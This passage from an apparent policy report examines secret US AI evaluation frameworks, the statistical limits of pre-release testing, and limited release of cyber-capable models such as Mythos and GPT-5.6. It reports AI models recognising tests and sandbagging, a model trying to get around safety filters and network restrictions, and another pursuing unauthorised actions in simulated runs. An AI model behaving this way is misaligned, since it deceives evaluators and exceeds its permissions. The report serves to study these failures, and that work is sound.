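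The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

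### How much needs to be secret?

Evaluators have good reason to hide the test questions. Models can learn the answers to a widely available test, which makes their scores meaningless, as Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop. Executive Order 14409 also gives a developer that wants to avoid the review a reason to want its model to do badly. If Heron's developer knew the exact hacking tasks, it could train Heron to fail those and leave its other hacking skills intact. Foreign spies might also learn from the questions which attacks the NSA fears or knows how to carry out.

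The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Developers could aim just below a published threshold, but if it is secret, they can't plan a launch with confidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set it so high that almost no model qualifies.

The secrecy of the framework's procedures seems hardest to justify. These procedures should cover matters such as how officials protect a developer's data and who can get early access. Publishing a confidentiality rule would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and the White House official defended the secrecy only by saying that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified.

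Groups that often disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any outcome. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that terms known only to powerful officials and companies invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Nolan (2026) reported concern that Washington may be giving some companies a head start. A small developer that wasn't at the August meeting has to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

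In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are public and easy to interpret. Taylor set up CAISI, according to his biography, and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Fully public benchmarks would have the problem that Fenkell describes, but an evaluator can publish its methods and results while keeping the questions private. UK AISI did much the same with Mythos, reporting that the model had taken over a simulated network but not how to repeat the attack.

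### Who checks the evaluators?

Secrecy is more worrying when no one outside the NSA can check its work. The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director then decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both sets the standard and verifies it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes.

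Suppose the NSA's tests allow Heron two hours for each hacking task, but Heron usually needs five. The NSA would conclude that Heron isn't dangerous enough to cover, and nobody who noticed the short time limit could object. Wrongly covering Heron would be less harmful, since the developer might lose up to 30 days on an unnecessary review.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department choose independent assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they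 would assess.

Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors examine the security of cloud services before agencies approve them. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The proposal would resolve the developer's conflict of interest but not the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already gives them much of their work. A centre that told the NSA director the threshold was wrong would be criticising its own client, like an auditor that fails Heron while hoping for another contract. The department would find it harder to suppress the assessor's classified report if the congressional intelligence committees also received it.

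The Federation considers the cost of the extra check manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities, but the check would also take time. An assessor that needed ten days would use a third of the government's 30-day window. The assessor could avoid some of this delay by checking the benchmark and threshold in advance, then reviewing only the results for each model.

CAISI has lost some of its independence. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.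 A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics feared officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would struggle to notice if officials had softened a result.

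Congress could give CAISI more protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and authorise up to $20 million a year, according to Transformer. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder to abolish, though the White House could still ignore its findings.

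### The EU can demand access

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office has the legal power under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also investigate a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office can require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

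Heron's developer could legally refuse CAISI, but if it sold Heron in Europe, refusing a valid request from the AI Office could cost it millions. The developer can also read the Act and the code of practice before deciding how to comply, whereas an American developer that wasn't at the White House meeting can't read the framework.

The EU's AI Office has the power to test models, but it also needs people who can do the testing. In 2025, the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. These outside specialists may never have seen the classified information that makes a national security laboratory useful. Intelligence agencies belong to the EU's member states, which would have to agree to share that information.

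The EU also relies more on the developer's own tests. The Office can investigate if a developer's pre-launch safety report looks inadequate, but the Act doesn't require it to run its own tests before every launch or to publish the results of an evaluation. Officials must also protect trade secrets. A European hospital that wants to know how good Heron is at hacking may therefore have to rely on what the developer or UK AISI chooses to publish.

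## How much can testing before release prove?

That hospital might read that UK AISI had let Heron attack a simulated company network ten times and that it had failed to take over the network each time. A single takeover would have proved that Heron could do it, but ten failures prove much less, because Heron might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time.

### Success proves more than failure

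A test gives a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least what it did in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can't give an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do (a process evaluators call "elicitation"). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common memory error) in a standard hacking test. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

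Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that prompts miss. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. In a later experiment, better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning got one type of locked model to write code at its real level. However, the method needs examples of good answers, which nobody can supply for an attack that hasn't been discovered.

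Testers can also give the model a larger budget, usually by raising its token cap. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect with a "time horizon", the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours when AISI described it in another report.

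Testing with a larger token budget can reveal more capabilities and need not cost much. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the higher cap cost about $10, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which many criminals could also afford.

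Extra tokens raise scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that a tenfold increase added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, while an increase of more than 600-fold added 0.3 points on a medical test. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish the whole curve of scores against token budget. A curve that has flattened is better evidence of a limit than a single score, but new tools could still raise the model's scores.

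To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only have to find the capabilities an attacker could find. In its safety framework, one company promises to use fine-tuning, better prompts and tools on a scale that matches the resources of likely attackers. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 75% on this point. Evaluators who can use versions without safeguards have an advantage over attackers, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

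### What 300 clean trials show

The auditor who tried 300 break-in requests on Heron, and saw it refuse them all, could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 similar requests would succeed. To get that figure, call Heron's true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

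(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

With more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives almost the same answer. The table's last column multiplies the rate by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate failures after launch.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
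|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

Ten failed attacks on the simulated network are therefore compatible with a success rate of one in four.

Some of the behaviour that worries developers is so rare that a small test would probably miss it. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions. These and similar attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, 300 trials would have about a 3% chance of producing at least one example.

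The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave one model the same prompt. They got no harmful answers at one "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are, but four at a higher temperature. They use an exact version of the calculation that sets a lower limit as well as an upper one, which raises the upper bound for 300 clean trials to 1.2%.

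Also, 300 prompts are not always independent trials. According to Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), the company's tests for extreme misbehaviour, such as blackmail, were mostly variants of three scenarios. If a model behaves well in 300 such variants, testers have learned how it handles only three situations.

Attackers weaken the bound further because they don't choose requests at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training. An attacker who learns of that trick can use it every time, even if a random sample of test requests never included it.

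*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for predicting rare failures without running millions of tests. The method gives each request a continuous risk score, then extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the much larger number that will arrive after launch. It assumes that later requests will resemble the sample.

### Models that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now tell the two apart more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

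*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and was asked which kind each one was. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as the more likely test between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. In each of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families, the newest model tested beat the older ones.

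Li and colleagues took their records of real use from public sources, which may differ from any one company's traffic. They also asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted. Other evidence suggests that models do. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would grade or reward it in 48% of samples. In 14%, it specifically recognised a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

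Models' written reasoning probably understates how often they recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. But on an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognised it as a test. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and did not always say so.

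Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Evaluators call such deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

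Suppose Heron recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of the 300 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the testers wouldn't know which 30. The upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

### Short tests and changing models

Evaluators need time to try different prompts, build tools, fine-tune the model and read the results. Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, according to the model's safety document, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Anthropic released the model in February. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", as quoted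 in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

That answer was honest but inconclusive, and Anthropic still had to decide on the release. The *International AI Safety Report* lists competition among the pressures against longer testing, because a developer that waits for further experiments may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

The model can also change after the test. In April, UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Anthropic later supplied a newer version under the same name. According to UK AISI results quoted in Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, the newer version completed a simulated attack on a power plant in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed in April. Anyone who relied on the April results would have underestimated the model Anthropic had by mid-May.

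Test results can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the large budgets a model needs to do its best work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that a model might later use newer models as tools.

### When an AI model marks the test

Evaluators can't grade 30,000 answers by hand in a few days, so they often use another AI model to do it. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade two of their benchmarks. A simple program can score capture-the-flag challenges, so they don't need an AI grader.

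If Heron's grader misses a random 20% of harmful answers, 300 clean grades put the upper bound at about 1.25% instead of 1%. Random errors of this size do little damage, but a grader that always misses one kind of harm, such as working attack code in an unusual programming language, is much worse. Heron could produce that code every time someone asked and still get a perfect score. People should regularly check a sample of the answers the grader marked as safe, including some of every important kind. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for measuring graders' reliability, which its *Science of Evaluations* lists among its 2025 work.

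### Deciding on a release

A test that finds a dangerous capability is easier to act on than one that doesn't. If Heron takes over the network, its developer has a good reason to hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. If Heron fails, the developer knows only that these testers, with these tools and this budget, didn't get it to succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly describes any capability claim that leaves out the test conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

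Developers nevertheless use negative results to justify releases. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its highest level of cyber risk and noted that, in testing, the models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on their own. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models whose agents broke into Hugging Face. This is compatible with the test result, since Sol did not act alone and Hugging Face may not have counted as a hardened target. But anyone who had treated the result as a ceiling on Sol's hacking ability would not have expected the break-in. OpenAI was more careful in September, when it added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

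It is better to take precautions when tests can't rule out a serious danger. The *International AI Safety Report* says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers can also revise their assessments after release. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low", but raised the rating to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

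Most proposed remedies try to make tests more like real use, or to find out how much the difference matters. Evaluators can build tests from real tasks and measure how easily models recognise them as tests. Li and colleagues want those measurements published alongside safety results. They also found that real conversations are hard to reuse, because even after they replaced the last nine messages with a new model's own, the remaining text affected whether models took the conversation for a test. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the signals linked to test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes.

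Watching models at work inside the company provides another kind of evidence. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR argued that traditional testing before release can't settle whether a model has done so, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

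Imperfect tests still catch gross failures, as defenders of testing point out. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, an earlier configuration of GPT-6 Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs, according to a summary of OpenAI's results by the software vendor MindStudio. At that rate, 30 runs would have a 98% chance of revealing the problem. A later configuration did so in 2 of 500 runs. Some of that improvement might come from the model recognising tests better, but a developer that skipped the tests would not have known about the problem at all.

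The earlier figure also gave OpenAI a baseline. A test that underestimates every model by a similar amount can still show which one is more dangerous. UK AISI defends its own measurements similarly in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, saying that no single result is precise but the direction of change has been consistent across models and methods. The size of the change is less certain. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A baseline also stops being useful once the test is too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's suite, even with the smaller budget, so those tasks could hardly show whether a successor was more capable.

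## How does limited release of a dangerous capability work?

If Heron does take over the simulated network, its developer can keep it off general sale but still give access to the people who defend real networks, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI tried an early form of limited release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write a fairly convincing page of text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, watched for misuse, and published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI no longer controlled when the public would get such a model, because two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy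 of the full model in August, using roughly $50,000 of cloud computing.

Staged release of this kind controls only the timing. Once OpenAI had published the weights, it couldn't take them back or see what people did with them. With GPT-3, in 2020, the company kept the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a model through a channel that limits what they can do with it and stops them from copying or altering it. The developer can also change or withdraw that access later.

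### Who gets in, and what they may do

The limited releases of 2026 mostly withhold a capability rather than a whole model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in areas such as hacking and biology, while vetted organisations get Mythos.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how security professionals can apply. Since October it has had three tiers.

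| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing attack code | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

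An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its registration number. For the upper two tiers, it must also attest that it runs background checks on staff, controls their devices and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A small security firm without an accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work.

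By default, customers may use the programme only for work on their own systems. A firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model directly. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic may, at its discretion, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

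Monitoring is less complete than the rest of the scheme. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse, but some customers are exempt and can use the programme without having their data retained. If an employee of one of these customers misused the model, investigators might have to rely on the customer's own logs.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, for individual accounts, compulsory hardware security keys. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. On a set of advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login, the public version of Sol complied 1.5% of the time and the Blue version 2.0%, because Sol still refused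 most requests without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time, so a stolen Red account would be far more useful to a criminal than a stolen Blue one.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a preview of Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company promised up to $100 million in free usage. It set no end date for the project and said it did not plan to release the preview to the public, though it hoped to offer similar models widely once it had strong enough safeguards.

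On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

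The government's order later that month interrupted the programme. With the government's approval, Anthropic then restored Mythos 5, starting with a set of US organisations. In August the company widened access through security firms and offered $35 million in usage credits to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier. The first partners' early access has so far lasted eight months, including the interruption.

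### GPT-5.6 and the government's role

The limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners was much shorter. It began on 26 June, with general release due 13 days later. The government had requested the limit, and Axios described this as the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

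OpenAI's public account is milder than Altman's memo to staff about these approvals. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could simply mean that officials saw a list. The announcement gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding who could use restricted models from both companies, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to the report, as summarised in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. CNBC's sources were anonymous, but their account fits Altman's memo and the way Mythos came back. It is also partly confirmed by Anthropic's current rules, under which the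 company reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The rules mention no joint review for the two lower tiers, so the government's role may now be narrower than CNBC described.

OpenAI opened its two Daybreak tiers on 10 August. A few days earlier it had delayed its next model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

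### Trusted partners

Under Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework, a developer can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to a covered frontier model (Federal Register). The partners are supposed to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The one-sentence clause doesn't specify what qualifies a partner, how long early access lasts, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree. The developer presumably decides, since the order creates no licensing power, but after June few companies would want to test that. The Federation of American Scientists wants public criteria based on an organisation's function. A regional power grid operator could then show that it qualified, and a company that officials had turned down could ask why.

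A separate clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations need the help most, but many have nobody on staff who could use Mythos, so a finished patch from their software supplier would be more useful to them than access to the model.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

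If 200 organisations scan the same popular software with the same model, they will find many of the same flaws and bury its maintainers in duplicate reports. The order therefore created a clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. It works in roughly this order:

1. Companies, agencies and open-source projects report flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build.
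2. Staff weed out duplicates and coordinate the scanning, so that two teams don't search the same code.
3. They confirm that each flaw is real.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
5. The clearinghouse passes the details to the organisations that need them.

The fifth step is delicate because a central list of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share the information without leaks (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). In August, CISA released a tool to spot duplicates and help with validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

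Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. The Treasury Department houses it, but *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle also relied on a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law that was due to expire in September 2026, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew it. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to fix first. That would be useful because too few people are available to make repairs.

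### What is a head start worth?

Suppose Heron's developer and its partners know of 1,000 flaws and can fix 20 a day. With a 30-day head start, they can fix 600. If a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone after 10 days, they will have fixed only 200, and attackers can look for the other 800.

The number of flaws closed is the daily rate of repair multiplied by the days until attackers have an equal tool, up to the total:

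flaws closed = min(1,000, 20 × days)

Each day of delay closes another 20 flaws until day 50, after which further delay closes none. The partners can do better than the formula predicts by starting with the most dangerous flaws, because fixing the worst 200 in ten days might prevent most of the damage. They will do worse if they keep finding new flaws, and at 20 new ones a day the list would never get shorter.

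Delaying a release doesn't fix any flaws unless someone uses the time to repair them. If only Heron can find these 1,000 flaws and nobody uses it for 30 days, all 1,000 will still be there afterward. The delay also hurts defenders who aren't partners, because attackers may find some of the flaws without Heron before those defenders can use it. A head start therefore helps when the partners can repair the software, attackers have nothing comparable to Heron, and the repairs reach the software's users.

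### How quickly do people fix flaws?

The example's rate of 20 repairs a day is too high for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) records the dashboard's figures for 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
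| Flaws that Anthropic knew had patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would patch 90 of the 1,000 flaws in the example during a 30-day head start, and 30 during a 10-day one. The backlog of reports roughly tripled while defenders had the better tool. Anthropic's models had flagged nearly 38,000 candidate flaws in all, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed.

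Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave several reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The early timing explained much less by November, when 12% of the reported flaws had known patches, compared with 6% in May.

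Companies that own their code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So early access does the most good where the recipient has the authority and staff to change the software.

A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In a large annual study of security breaches, covered in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, so a 30-day head start would have run out before the typical fix was complete. These figures predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws.

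Outsiders have found it hard to check Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard's headline figures with the detailed list below them. The headline figure was 421 patched flaws, but the list showed 202 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as high or critical in severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

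Garrity works for a company that sells competing information about flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. His figures suggest that the thousands of "serious" flaws in Anthropic's announcements include many that maintainers would call moderate. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding before revealing the details, so it can't change a finding later without others being able to tell.

### Favouritism and exclusion

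Limited release gives a developer, or the government, something valuable to hand out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so a smaller competitor without Mythos had reason to worry about losing customers. If access requires government approval, officials may also reward companies they like. This is hard to check when the list of trusted partners is secret, as Nolan noted in August.

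Anthropic replies that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including people who never had access to the model. On that view, it makes sense to choose organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people, even though this favours large ones. The argument holds for Windows or Firefox, but not for a hospital whose weakness is in a booking system that a local contractor wrote in 2009. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200.

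The October tiers partly address the complaint. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in about two days. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, even if they do the same work as an employee of a testing firm.

A US government decision can also cut off foreign defenders' access overnight. A Spanish water company that had built its security checks around Mythos would have lost them in June. According to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the new framework. American officials have some reason to be careful, since a foreign agency could use Mythos to attack as well as defend. But American companies run software written all over the world, so excluding foreign maintainers would leave American networks vulnerable too.

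### Leaks

Every new partner gives someone another chance to steal a password or misuse an account. If each partner has a 1% chance of this happening in a year, the chance of at least one case is about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. Seat limits, hardware keys and background checks lower the risk per partner, but a developer that keeps widening access should plan for a leak as well as try to prevent one.

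An unauthorised group may already have gained access to Mythos. The evidence is weak, because it comes from The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles an AI model writes, which was relaying another outlet's report. Even if the report is true, structured access limits the damage, because the group would have been using the model on Anthropic's servers and the company could cut them off as soon as it noticed. But it couldn't undo what they had learned, and a single evening might be enough to find a usable flaw.

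### Rivals and open weights

Another developer can also end a head start by producing a comparable model. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with the Mythos preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working attacks. Attackers would have to defeat the public version's filters and refusals before they had an equal tool, and OpenAI could repair any weakness they found.

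An open-weight model of the same ability would reduce defenders' head start much more than a closed one. Anyone could download it, train away its refusals and run it in private, with no identity check, monitoring or account to suspend.

The best open-weight models, mostly from Chinese developers, are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, though the gap in hacking could be wider or narrower. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That window is now beginning. White House staff discussed open models with companies at the August meetings, but a voluntary American framework gives a Chinese developer little reason to delay a release.

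Supporters of open models point out that they also reach the defenders whom limited release leaves out. Nobody can revoke the Spanish water company's copy of an open model. Public models could already find many flaws before Mythos, as Anthropic acknowledged in May, though they were worse at finding the subtlest ones or turning them into attacks. These are good reasons to give defenders capable tools, but they don't remove the timing problem, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can start on the day of the download.

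Limited release gives defenders time only until a comparable open model arrives, regardless of the closed developer's own launch plan. At the pace of the past five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that have no known fix. Keeping Mythos restricted for another month would give them time to patch about 100 of those flaws, so paying more people to write and install patches would probably do more good.

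## Who has the power to stop a release?

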